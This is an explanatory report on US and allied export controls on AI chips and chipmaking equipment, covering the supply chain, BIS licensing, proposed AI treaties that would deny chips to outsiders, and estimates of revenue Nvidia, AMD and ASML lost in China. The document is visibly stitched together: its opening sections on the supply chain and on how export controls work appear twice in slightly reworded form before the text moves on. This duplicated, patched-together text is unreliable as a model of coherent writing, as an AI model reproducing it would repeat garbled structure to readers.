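# Chip exporters' commercial losses and the pressure to relax AI trade restrictions

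## What do AI chip restrictions withhold, and from whom?

AI chip restrictions are limits that governments place on sales of the processors used to train and run AI systems, and of the parts and machines used to make those processors. The most important ones in force are US export controls, which began in October 2022 and mainly target China. Chip designers, memory makers and equipment firms lose revenue when a government forbids a sale, and some have pressed Washington to loosen the rules. Several researchers have proposed a second use for such restrictions, in which states that sign an international agreement on AI would refuse chips to states that do not. It is far from clear that the signatories would keep refusing while their own companies lost business. Much of the evidence on this question comes from the US controls, although they are not a treaty.

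### The supply chain

Denial is a refusal to sell chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology to a country or its companies. It hurts only if the country cannot buy the same thing from someone else. A country can find another seller for most goods, but AI chips are unusual because one to three companies dominate most steps of their production, and nearly all of those companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it.

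Chip production starts with design, and the leading designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. All four are American, and Nvidia is well ahead of the rest. They draw their circuits with specialised software, much of it from two other American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, and other companies manufacture the chips.

TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers for most advanced chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced fabrication at about 90%.

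A processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

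Packaging then joins the processor and memory. TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. More companies compete in conventional packaging, including large Chinese firms such as JCET, but TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that AI chips need.

Chipmaking depends on specialized machines, and the scarcest are those for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which print the finest circuits. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes them. MacroPolo, a research project on China's economy, estimates that each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older, but chipmakers can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes. Other equipment lays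 down thin films of material or etches them away. The large makers of this equipment are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

So the five places that matter are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear treaties, compares this concentration with nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one.

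Which governments have to cooperate depends on who can supply each step of the chain. The Netherlands can withhold EUV machines by itself, but South Korea can't do the same with HBM because Micron could take the orders. A country refused finished chips can still have its own designs made if it can buy memory, machines or TSMC's services. A serious attempt at denial therefore has to cover several steps at once, and several governments have to take part or at least tolerate it.

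The restrictions would withhold only a narrow range of chips. The same paper cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips by number, so ordinary trade in electronics could continue. It also argues that stockpiling would not help a buyer for long, because each generation of chips is soon out of date. That seems right for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but the argument is weaker for chipmaking equipment, which stays useful for longer.

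### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled goods and gives each kind a number, which for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), the rules' measure of computing power, and on its TPP per unit of silicon area.

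Companies can still sell a chip that is on the list, but they need an export licence for certain destinations, buyers or uses. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes the procedure. The company applies to BIS, which reviews the application along with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president. If the departments disagree, the case can also reach the president through a series of committees.

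The standard for reviewing licence applications matters as much as the list of restricted items. For China, the 2022 rule set a "presumption of denial", which means BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant brings enough evidence to overturn the presumption. Case-by-case review has no such presumption, and lawyers take the phrase to mean that BIS is willing to issue licences. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the newest rules, also describes a presumption of approval, which BIS now applies to most advanced chips bound for the United Arab Emirates.

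A government can thus loosen a control without changing the list. It can change the standard of review, or simply grant the licence, as BIS did in August 2025 when it approved sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to fit the US limits. Companies that complain about export controls therefore need only get an application approved, rather than a law repealed.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so American rules would be of limited use if they covered only goods made in America. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology. BIS first applied the rule to chips on a large scale in 2020, against the Chinese company Huawei, and added a version for advanced computing in October 2022.

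The legal text, BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, sets two tests for that version. First, the chip must be of a controlled kind and the direct product either of specified technology or software under US control, or of a plant in which some essential piece of equipment came from such American technology. Testing equipment counts, so a single machine can be enough. The second test is where the chip is going. The November 2024 text covered chips that the seller knew were bound for listed groups of countries, or for a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The scope has since become worldwide, and BIS kept it that way in a new rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

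US rules can apply to an AI chip that a Chinese firm designs and a Taiwanese plant makes, even if no American company is a party to the deal and nothing crosses an American border. If the plant depends on one essential American machine, it needs a licence from Washington to deliver the chip.

On paper, this rule gives the United States a veto over much of the chain without asking anyone. In practice, Washington has also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their equipment controls into line with its own, and it exempts countries that adopt equivalent controls from some of its licensing requirements. I don't think the rule is a substitute for allies' consent, and apparently the officials who wrote it didn't either.

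## What do AI chip restrictions withhold, and from whom?

AI chip restrictions are government limits on sales of the processors used to train and run AI systems, and of the parts and machines used to make those processors. The most important ones in force are US export controls, which date from October 2022 and are aimed mainly at China. Chip designers, memory makers and equipment firms lose revenue when a government forbids a sale, and some of them have pressed Washington to loosen the rules. Several researchers have also proposed that states that sign an international agreement on AI should refuse chips to states that do not. It is far from clear that the signatories would keep refusing while their own companies lost business. Much of the evidence on this question comes from the US controls, although they are not a treaty.

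### The supply chain

Denial is a refusal to sell chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology to a country or its companies. It hurts the country only if it cannot buy the same thing elsewhere. Most goods are available from other sellers, but AI chips are unusual because a handful of companies dominate each step of their production, and nearly all of them are in the United States or friendly countries.

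The first step in making an AI chip is designing it. The leading designers are the American firms Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, with Nvidia well ahead. They design their chips with specialised software, much of it from two other American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, and leave the manufacturing to others.

TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers for most advanced chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced fabrication at about 90%.

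A processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The three firms that make it are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

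The next step is joining the processor and memory. TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Conventional packaging is more open to competition, and China has large firms that do it, such as JCET, but TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that AI chips need.

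Making these chips requires specialized machines. The scarcest are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. According to MacroPolo, a research project on China's economy, each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older, but chipmakers can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes. The large makers of equipment that deposits or etches thin films of material are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

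The five places that matter are therefore the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear treaties, compares the AI chip supply chain with nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one.

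Which governments have to cooperate depends on the details of the supply chain. The Netherlands can withhold EUV machines by itself, but South Korea cannot do the same with HBM, since Micron could take some of the orders. Refusing to sell finished chips is not enough, because a country that can still buy memory, machines or TSMC's services can have chips of its own design made. A serious attempt at denial therefore has to cover several steps at once, and several governments have to take part or at least tolerate it.

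The restrictions would be narrow. The same paper cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips by number, so ordinary trade in electronics could continue. It also argues that stockpiling cannot get a buyer around the restrictions for long, because each generation of chips is soon out of date. That seems right for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but it applies less to chipmaking equipment, which stays useful for longer.

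### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export rules for goods that have both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled goods and gives each kind a number, which for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in the US rules, and on its TPP per unit of silicon area.

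A chip on the list can still be sold, but the seller needs an export licence for certain destinations, buyers or uses. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report from the US Congress's auditors, describes the procedure. The company applies to BIS, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review the application. BIS has 90 days to decide or refer it to the president. If the departments disagree, the case can go through a series of committees and then to the president.

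The standard for reviewing licence applications matters as much as the list. For China, the 2022 rule set a "presumption of denial", which means BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant provides enough evidence to overturn the presumption. Case-by-case review has no such presumption, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the newest rules, takes the phrase to mean that BIS is open to issuing licences. BIS now applies a presumption of approval to most advanced chips bound for the United Arab Emirates.

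A government can loosen an export control without changing the list of controlled items, either by changing the standard of review or by granting a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that BIS approved sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to fit the US limits, in August 2025. Companies that dislike a control can therefore seek approval of a licence application rather than the repeal of a law.

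TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, so American rules that covered only goods made in America would be of limited use. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over certain goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that anyone made for the Chinese company Huawei with US technology, software or equipment, and in October 2022 it added a version for advanced computing.

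BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets two tests for that version. The first is that the chip must be of a controlled kind and must be the direct product either of specified technology or software under US control, or of a plant in which some essential piece of equipment came from such American technology. Testing equipment counts, so a single machine can be enough. The second test is the chip's destination. In the November 2024 text, it covered chips that the seller knew were bound for listed groups of countries, or for a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The scope has since become worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept it so in a new rule of November 2026.

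US rules can cover an advanced AI chip even when no American company is a party to the deal and nothing crosses an American border. For example, a Chinese firm might design such a chip and ask a Taiwanese plant to make it. If the plant depends on even one essential machine of the specified American kind, it needs a licence from Washington to deliver the chip.

On paper, the rule gives the United States a veto over much of the chip supply chain without other countries' consent, but US officials have still sought their allies' agreement. They negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring those countries' equipment controls into line with US controls, and the United States exempts countries that adopt equivalent controls from some of its licensing requirements.

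### The controls since 2022, and their target

BIS issued the first of the present controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the company made the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits by exchanging data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. On 17 October 2023 BIS restricted those chips too, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rules. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of HBM to China, extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to its Entity List of foreign companies and people that sellers need extra licences to supply.

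By late November 2026, sellers needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 45 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. The November 2026 rule also covers rented computing power, requiring a licence if a supplier knows that a data centre in any country will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to these companies.

The stated purpose has always been national security. BIS described the rules of 2022 and 2023 as limits on China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage", and the GAO report lists military modernisation, nuclear weapons and espionage among the uses that worried the agency. Other countries are on the licence list partly because of diversion, in which controlled goods reach a prohibited user through a permitted buyer or country. There is no AI treaty that a country could join to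 get off the list.

### Why an AI agreement might refuse chips to outsiders

Proposals for an international agreement to restrict AI development are fairly detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Members would ban the largest training runs and put every sizeable group of AI chips under inspection. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

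Limits of this kind bind only the states that accept them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China stopped together, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, directed mainly at states outside the agreement. Without the hardware, those states cannot easily race ahead while the members hold back.

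The paper on nuclear-style institutions puts more weight on getting states to join. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that follow common safety and security rules, and let others check, could buy advanced chips in quantity. The agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose members may not export nuclear material to states outside the inspection system. The paper argues that members would also have a selfish reason to refuse sales to non-compliant countries, because a "compute haven" with lax rules would undercut their own AI companies, much as a tax haven reduces other countries' tax revenue. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related scheme by Trager and others, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had trade measures against non-parties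 decades ago.

These plans differ on who would be outside the coalition, the group of supplier states that would refuse sales together. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead it. The nuclear-style paper describes a club of US allies without China as more likely. If China joined, suppliers could in principle sell to inspected Chinese data centres and would forgo only smaller markets. They would give up much the same customers as under the present controls for as long as China stayed out.

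The two purposes also require different things of the coalition. Denial slows a non-party down even if nobody announced it beforehand. But it gives the non-party a reason to join only if the non-party expects the refusals to last until it signs. A government that expects the coalition to give way in a year or two can just wait. A government that already gets its chips on easy terms, as the Emirates now do, has little reason to sign for the sake of access unless it believes that access would otherwise end. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar weakness among members, saying that it appears difficult to make shared export controls robust against a member that later decides to break them.

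### When a threat to refuse is credible

A threat is credible if the person making it would still find it worth carrying out when the time came. Suppose a miller earns $1,000 a month selling flour to a bakery whose waste pollutes his stream, doing $300 of damage a month. He threatens to stop selling unless the baker cleans up. If he carried out the threat, he would lose $1,000 a month and save at most $300, or nothing if the baker bought flour elsewhere and kept polluting. The baker can work this out too, so he ignores the threat, and the miller keeps selling. The threat would be credible if the damage were $2,000 a month and the baker had no other mill to buy from.

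When a coalition restricts chip exports, governments threaten to withhold the chips and count the gain in security, while the lost sales fall on companies such as Nvidia, SK Hynix and ASML. These companies answer to shareholders and have access to the officials who grant licences. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the downsides of their plan and consider them worth paying, but those who would have to pay did not write the plan. How much do these companies lose when a government tells them to refuse a customer, and how long will they accept those losses before they lobby for a change in policy?

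## How much revenue have AI chip designers lost in China?

As the largest AI chip designer, Nvidia has the most to lose from a ban on sales to China, and most of the public figures come from its accounts. People often confuse three of these figures. A write-down is the cost of chips and parts that a company has bought, or promised to buy, and no longer expects to sell. Unshipped orders are sales that customers had ordered but a restriction blocked. The third figure, the market a company says it could have had, is usually much larger than either because it includes sales that nobody ordered. Unshipped orders and this hypothetical market both count as forgone revenue, meaning sales a supplier would have made without the restriction, but only the orders appear in any company's books.

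### The H20 charge and the unshipped orders

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for Chinese customers, so it could not easily sell the stock elsewhere. Nvidia (2025) reported that in the quarter that ended on 27 April, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a charge of $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchases it had already promised to make. It forecast revenue of $45 billion for the next quarter, after allowing for a loss of about $8 billion in H20 sales.

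Nvidia therefore lost about $10.5 billion in revenue over the two quarters, $2.5 billion in one and $8 billion in the other. The $4.6 billion came from chips Nvidia sold, so it is not a loss. The $4.5 billion charge is a real cost, but adding it to the $10.5 billion would count some of the same chips twice.

Suppose a baker spends $40 on a wedding cake and expects the couple to pay $100, but they cancel and nobody else wants the cake. The baker has lost $40 instead of making $60, so he is $100 worse off. That equals his lost revenue and already includes the wasted $40. If the couple had cancelled before he bought the ingredients, he would have been only $60 worse off. A cancelled order can therefore reduce profit by at most the lost revenue, and by less if the seller has not yet paid all the costs of filling it.

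The charge reduced Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods sold, from 71.3% to 61.0%, and reduced its after-tax profit by about $3.7 billion. Nvidia still made a net profit of $18.8 billion in the quarter.

The $2.5 billion part of the $10.5 billion is more reliable than the $8 billion part, because it covers less than three weeks and describes sales that Nvidia was about to make. The $8 billion is a forecast by a company that had an interest in showing that the rule was expensive. It looks reasonable compared with the previous quarter, when sold and unshipped H20s together came to $7.1 billion, although Chinese customers may have been buying early because they expected a ban. Nvidia's forecasts for China can also be far off. In August 2026 it assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in the following quarter, and it then sold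 $2.4 billion of licensed chips there.

AMD had similar but smaller losses because the licence requirement also covered its MI308, another chip for the Chinese market. AMD told investors in May 2025 to expect about $1.5 billion less revenue that year, and in the second quarter it took charges of about $800 million. After Washington granted licences, AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025 and reversed about $360 million of the charges, which had been based on lower expected sales.

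HBM makers also lose business when Nvidia or AMD cannot sell a chip. Adding their losses to the chip designers' would count the same money twice, because the designers pay for the memory out of their chip revenue. Only memory that would have been sold directly to Chinese buyers is a separate loss. The split still matters to a coalition, because the memory makers' part of the loss would fall on South Korea and Nvidia's would fall on the United States.

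### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia also reports its annual revenue from Chinese customers. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025. The figures for fiscal 2024 to 2026 come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), part of its annual report, and the figures for the first half of fiscal 2027 come from Nvidia (2026), its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026. The two earliest rows come from the annual reports for those years, which used a different method.

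| Fiscal year | China, including Hong Kong | All countries | China's share | How Nvidia assigned revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | $26.9 billion | 26% | Billing address |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | $27.0 billion | 21% | Billing address |
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% | Customer's headquarters |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% | Customer's headquarters |
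| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% | Customer's headquarters |
| 2027, first half | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% | Customer's headquarters |

Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue from the United States was $61.3 billion under the old method, according to Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*, and is $77.5 billion under the new one. The change raised the China figure for the same year from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, so the first two rows of the table are not directly comparable with the others. Under the old method, China's share of revenue had already fallen to 13% by fiscal 2025, half its fiscal 2022 level.

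Neither method shows where customers use the chips. If a server maker headquartered in China assembles Nvidia systems for a customer in Europe, Nvidia counts the sale as Chinese. A sale to an American cloud company counts as American even if that company rents the chips to a Chinese company.

Sales to customers headquartered in China can be a misleading measure of what Nvidia ships there. In the quarter to July 2026, these customers bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia's products. Yet Nvidia reports that shipments to China of its Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Nvidia could still ship graphics cards for games and workstations to China, but these are very unlikely to explain the remaining $7 billion or so, because its worldwide sales of everything outside the data centre were only $7.2 billion.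 Some of the remainder was probably networking equipment, or systems that Chinese companies bought for use or resale outside China.

Subject to these warnings, the table shows that Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in fiscal 2025, more than two years after the first controls. Revenue grew because the company kept designing weaker chips that it could sell there. Nvidia may have lost some sales to the early controls, but its China business still grew.

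Nvidia's revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion in fiscal 2026. That is only about half of what the company says it lost on the H20 in two quarters, so its other sales to Chinese customers must have grown. The year-on-year fall therefore understates forgone revenue. Most of the decline in China's share of Nvidia's revenue, from 19% to 9%, came from growth in other countries, so the change in share overstates the loss. Even if Chinese customers had spent $25.0 billion again in fiscal 2026, their share would have fallen to 11%.

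### The claim of a $50 billion market

The largest figure comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026. He estimated that China was worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call. The summary links the figure to data-centre products more competitive than those Nvidia could ship. The estimate is twice what Nvidia earned from all its Chinese customers in its best year.

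The estimate is not absurd as a guess about demand. H20 sales and unshipped orders came to $7.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025, and Nvidia expected about $8 billion in the next quarter, equivalent to $28 billion to $32 billion a year. Chinese companies might well have spent 50% more on better chips than the H20, at a time when Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue was doubling within a year.

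The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no effect on revenue. The Jefferies estimate is similar in size to Huang's number but cannot be used to check it, because it concerns newer chips in other countries, and some of those data centres presumably have customers who are not Chinese.

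Nvidia's loss would be less than the full $50 billion, however, if Chinese companies were already renting its chips abroad on anything like this scale. A company that could buy chips for its own data centres in China would rent fewer in Malaysia or elsewhere, so some of the $50 billion would have replaced sales that Nvidia made anyway.

The claim also depends on Washington permitting the sale of chips good enough to compete, Chinese chipmakers leaving Nvidia most of the market, and Beijing letting its companies buy Nvidia's chips. So far Washington has licensed only the H20 and other Hopper products. Nvidia also asked to sell the more advanced Blackwell chips, but the administration did not approve the request, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

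The assumption that Beijing would consent seems to be the weakest of these, because direct evidence contradicts it. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports about $60 million in revenue from the H20 licences of August 2025, less than 1% of what the company had expected to sell in a single quarter before the ban. VectorShift's summary attributes the missing orders to geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China, but according to Nvidia's later filings, the Chinese government restricted the sales.

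The H200 did somewhat better. Nvidia received licences from February 2026 but sold none in the quarter to April, and in the first half of the fiscal year it took a $0.4 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In the quarter to 25 October it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its revenue for the quarter. A full year at that rate would bring in less than $10 billion. Nvidia then stopped shipping these products to China. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters.

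Beijing's decisions were partly a response to American ones, so the losses after August 2025 can't all be attributed to Beijing. For example, according to Nvidia's filing for July 2026, after US legislators proposed mandatory features in AI chips, China's government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers. If Washington had never restricted the chips, Beijing might have had less reason to push its companies towards domestic ones. But China also wants its own chip industry for other reasons, and might eventually have limited Nvidia's sales anyway. Nobody can say how much of the market Nvidia would have kept without the US restrictions.

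The $50 billion figure is best read as a guess at what Chinese companies would spend on Nvidia's chips in a year if neither the US nor the Chinese government interfered, so it is too high as an estimate of the revenue lost to US controls alone.

### How much revenue Nvidia has forgone in total

The total depends mostly on what would have happened without the licence requirement. The estimates below cover 9 April 2025 to 25 October 2026. They leave out October 2022 to early April 2025, when Nvidia could replace each restricted chip with a weaker one and its Chinese revenue was mostly growing. Nvidia probably lost some sales then too, but there is no figure for that period's unshipped orders like the one for the H20.

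| Estimate | Chips Nvidia could have sold | What Beijing would have done | Calculation | Forgone revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | H20s, counted until late July 2025 | Blocked later sales anyway | $2.5 billion + $8 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Middle | H20s, at $8 billion a quarter | Allowed the sales | $2.5 billion + 6 quarters × $8 billion − $3.4 billion | About $47 billion |
| High | Competitive chips, at $50 billion a year | Allowed the sales | 1.55 years × $50 billion − $3.4 billion | About $74 billion |

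The $3.4 billion is what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China during the period: $60 million from the H20, at most $0.9 billion from Hopper chips in the quarter to July 2026, and $2.4 billion in the following quarter. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) confirms that the company shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China in the quarter to April 2026, so nothing is subtracted for those months. The low estimate needs no subtraction because it ends before the licences arrived.

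The low estimate has the best evidence behind it. It counts only the months in which the US government blocked sales and Nvidia had orders or a forecast for them. It probably somewhat understates the revenue lost to US policy, because it assumes that every later refusal by China would have happened anyway and leaves out potential sales of the better chips that the US never licensed.

The middle estimate assumes that Chinese customers would have kept buying the H20 at the same rate for another year and a half. That is doubtful, because the chip was already behind newer chips in April 2025. Most customers elsewhere had switched quickly, and worldwide sales of the whole Hopper generation were only about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary. But Chinese customers could not buy Blackwell, so they might have stayed with the H20 for longer.

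The high estimate has all the problems of the $50 billion claim. It also assumes the market stayed that size for the whole period, which could be too low if Chinese demand grew as fast as demand elsewhere. It is an upper figure for what Nvidia might have earned if both governments had cooperated, and it does not account for chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

The high figure may matter more for lobbying than the best-supported one, because a company decides how hard to press for a licence based on what it thinks it could earn. Huang was thinking of $50 billion a year, while Nvidia could document $10.5 billion in damage. A coalition that looked only at documented losses would underestimate the pressure from its own suppliers.

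Nvidia's revenue over the seven quarters to October 2026 was about $510 billion, including $115.8 billion in the last quarter. The low estimate of lost revenue is about 2% of that total, and the high estimate is about 15%. Neither estimate subtracts anything Nvidia earned by selling other customers chips it could have made for China.

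## How much have makers of chipmaking equipment lost?

Export controls affect equipment makers differently from chip designers, because governments have barred sales of the most advanced machines but still allow sales of many older ones. A Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy the newest lithography machine can buy older ones, and if it expects a ban next year, it can buy this year. The controls can therefore shift sales between products or years without reducing the total.

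### ASML's sales in China

ASML sells machines, which it calls system sales, and services and upgrades machines customers already own, which it calls installed-base sales. China's share of system sales is higher than its share of total revenue (41% versus 36% in 2024). The table covers system sales only.

| Year | ASML's system sales, all countries | China's share | System sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
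| 2022 | €15.4 billion | 15% | €2.3 billion |
| 2023 | €21.9 billion | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | €21.8 billion | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | €24.5 billion | About 32% | About €7.9 billion |
| 2026 (expected) | About €32.6 billion | About 20% | About €6.5 billion |

The worldwide figures for 2022 and 2023 are total sales minus installed-base sales, from ASML (2024). The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*. China's share comes from Counterpoint Research for 2022 and 2023, and from Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026) for 2024. Tom's Hardware describes the 41% as a share of units, but the table uses it as a share of sales, which is how ASML normally divides its business by region.

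China bought an estimated €7.9 billion of machines from ASML in 2025, down from €8.9 billion in 2024. ASML's *Strategic report* puts China at 36.1% of total sales in 2024 (€10.2 billion) and 29.1% in 2025 (€9.5 billion), but those totals include servicing and upgrades. Subtracting machines from the 2024 total leaves €1.3 billion of servicing and upgrades, about a fifth of ASML's installed-base sales that year. The estimate for 2025 assumes that China's share of those sales was about the same.

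The 2026 row is an estimate based on the assumptions that ASML meets its forecast of €44 billion to €45 billion in total sales and that installed-base sales in the fourth quarter match those in the third. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, expects about 20% of system sales to come from China, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026).

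ASML's sales to China almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, while the United States and the Netherlands tightened their export controls. They have fallen since, but the €6.5 billion expected for 2026 is still nearly three times the 2022 figure. China's share of ASML's sales has halved since 2024, partly because ASML now sells much more to everyone else. If worldwide sales had stayed at their 2024 level of €21.8 billion, China's share in 2026 would be 30%.

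The quarterly figures vary more. Clubic (2026) reported that ASML's sales in China rose by 109% between the second and third quarters of 2026, as China's share went from 14% to 23%. ASML (2026) reported total sales of €9.326 billion in the second quarter, including €2.762 billion from the installed base. System sales were therefore €6.564 billion, and China's 14% was about €0.92 billion. In the third quarter, ASML (2026) reported total sales of €11.662 billion, including €3.289 billion from the installed base. System sales were therefore €8.373 billion, and China's 23% was about €1.93 billion.

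The increase works out at 110%, close to the reported figure, but it could be anything from 98% to 122% because both percentages are rounded. It also follows a very weak quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, China accounted for 42% of almost €5.6 billion in system sales, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, which is about €2.3 billion. ASML's machine sales to China in the third quarter of 2026 were therefore still well below those of a year earlier.

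### Stockpiling before the rules tightened

Most of the 2023 surge came in the second half of the year. China's share was 8% in the first quarter and 46% in the third, according to a timeline that Caixin Global labels as AI-generated in *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). Counterpoint Research gives 39% for the fourth quarter. On these figures, China bought about €2.4 billion of machines in the third quarter and €2.2 billion in the fourth, together nearly three-quarters of its purchases for the year.

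The Dutch government introduced limits on some DUV machines in 2023, and on 1 January 2024 it revoked ASML's export licences for two models. Chinese chipmakers had a good reason to take delivery before that date.

The surge probably had other causes besides the rush to beat the Dutch deadline. Caixin Global's headline attributes it to a backlog, so customers had presumably ordered some of the machines earlier. Counterpoint Research cites demand for equipment to make mid-range and older chips. The rush also can't explain why sales rose again in 2024, although customers may have been stockpiling permitted machines in case governments barred those next.

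Stockpiling makes it easy to overestimate a supplier's loss. Suppose a chipmaker plans to buy two machines a year for five years. It hears that a ban may be coming, so it buys five in each of the first two years and none after that. A supplier that compared the third year with the second would report a loss of five machines a year, even though it had sold all ten that the customer planned to buy. The supplier loses revenue only if the customer would later have wanted more than ten.

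For this reason, 2024 is a poor baseline for ASML. China will have bought about €32 billion of ASML's machines over the five years in the table, an average of €6.4 billion a year, and its expected purchases for 2026 are close to that average. But 2022 is also a poor baseline if ASML was behind on its Chinese orders that year.

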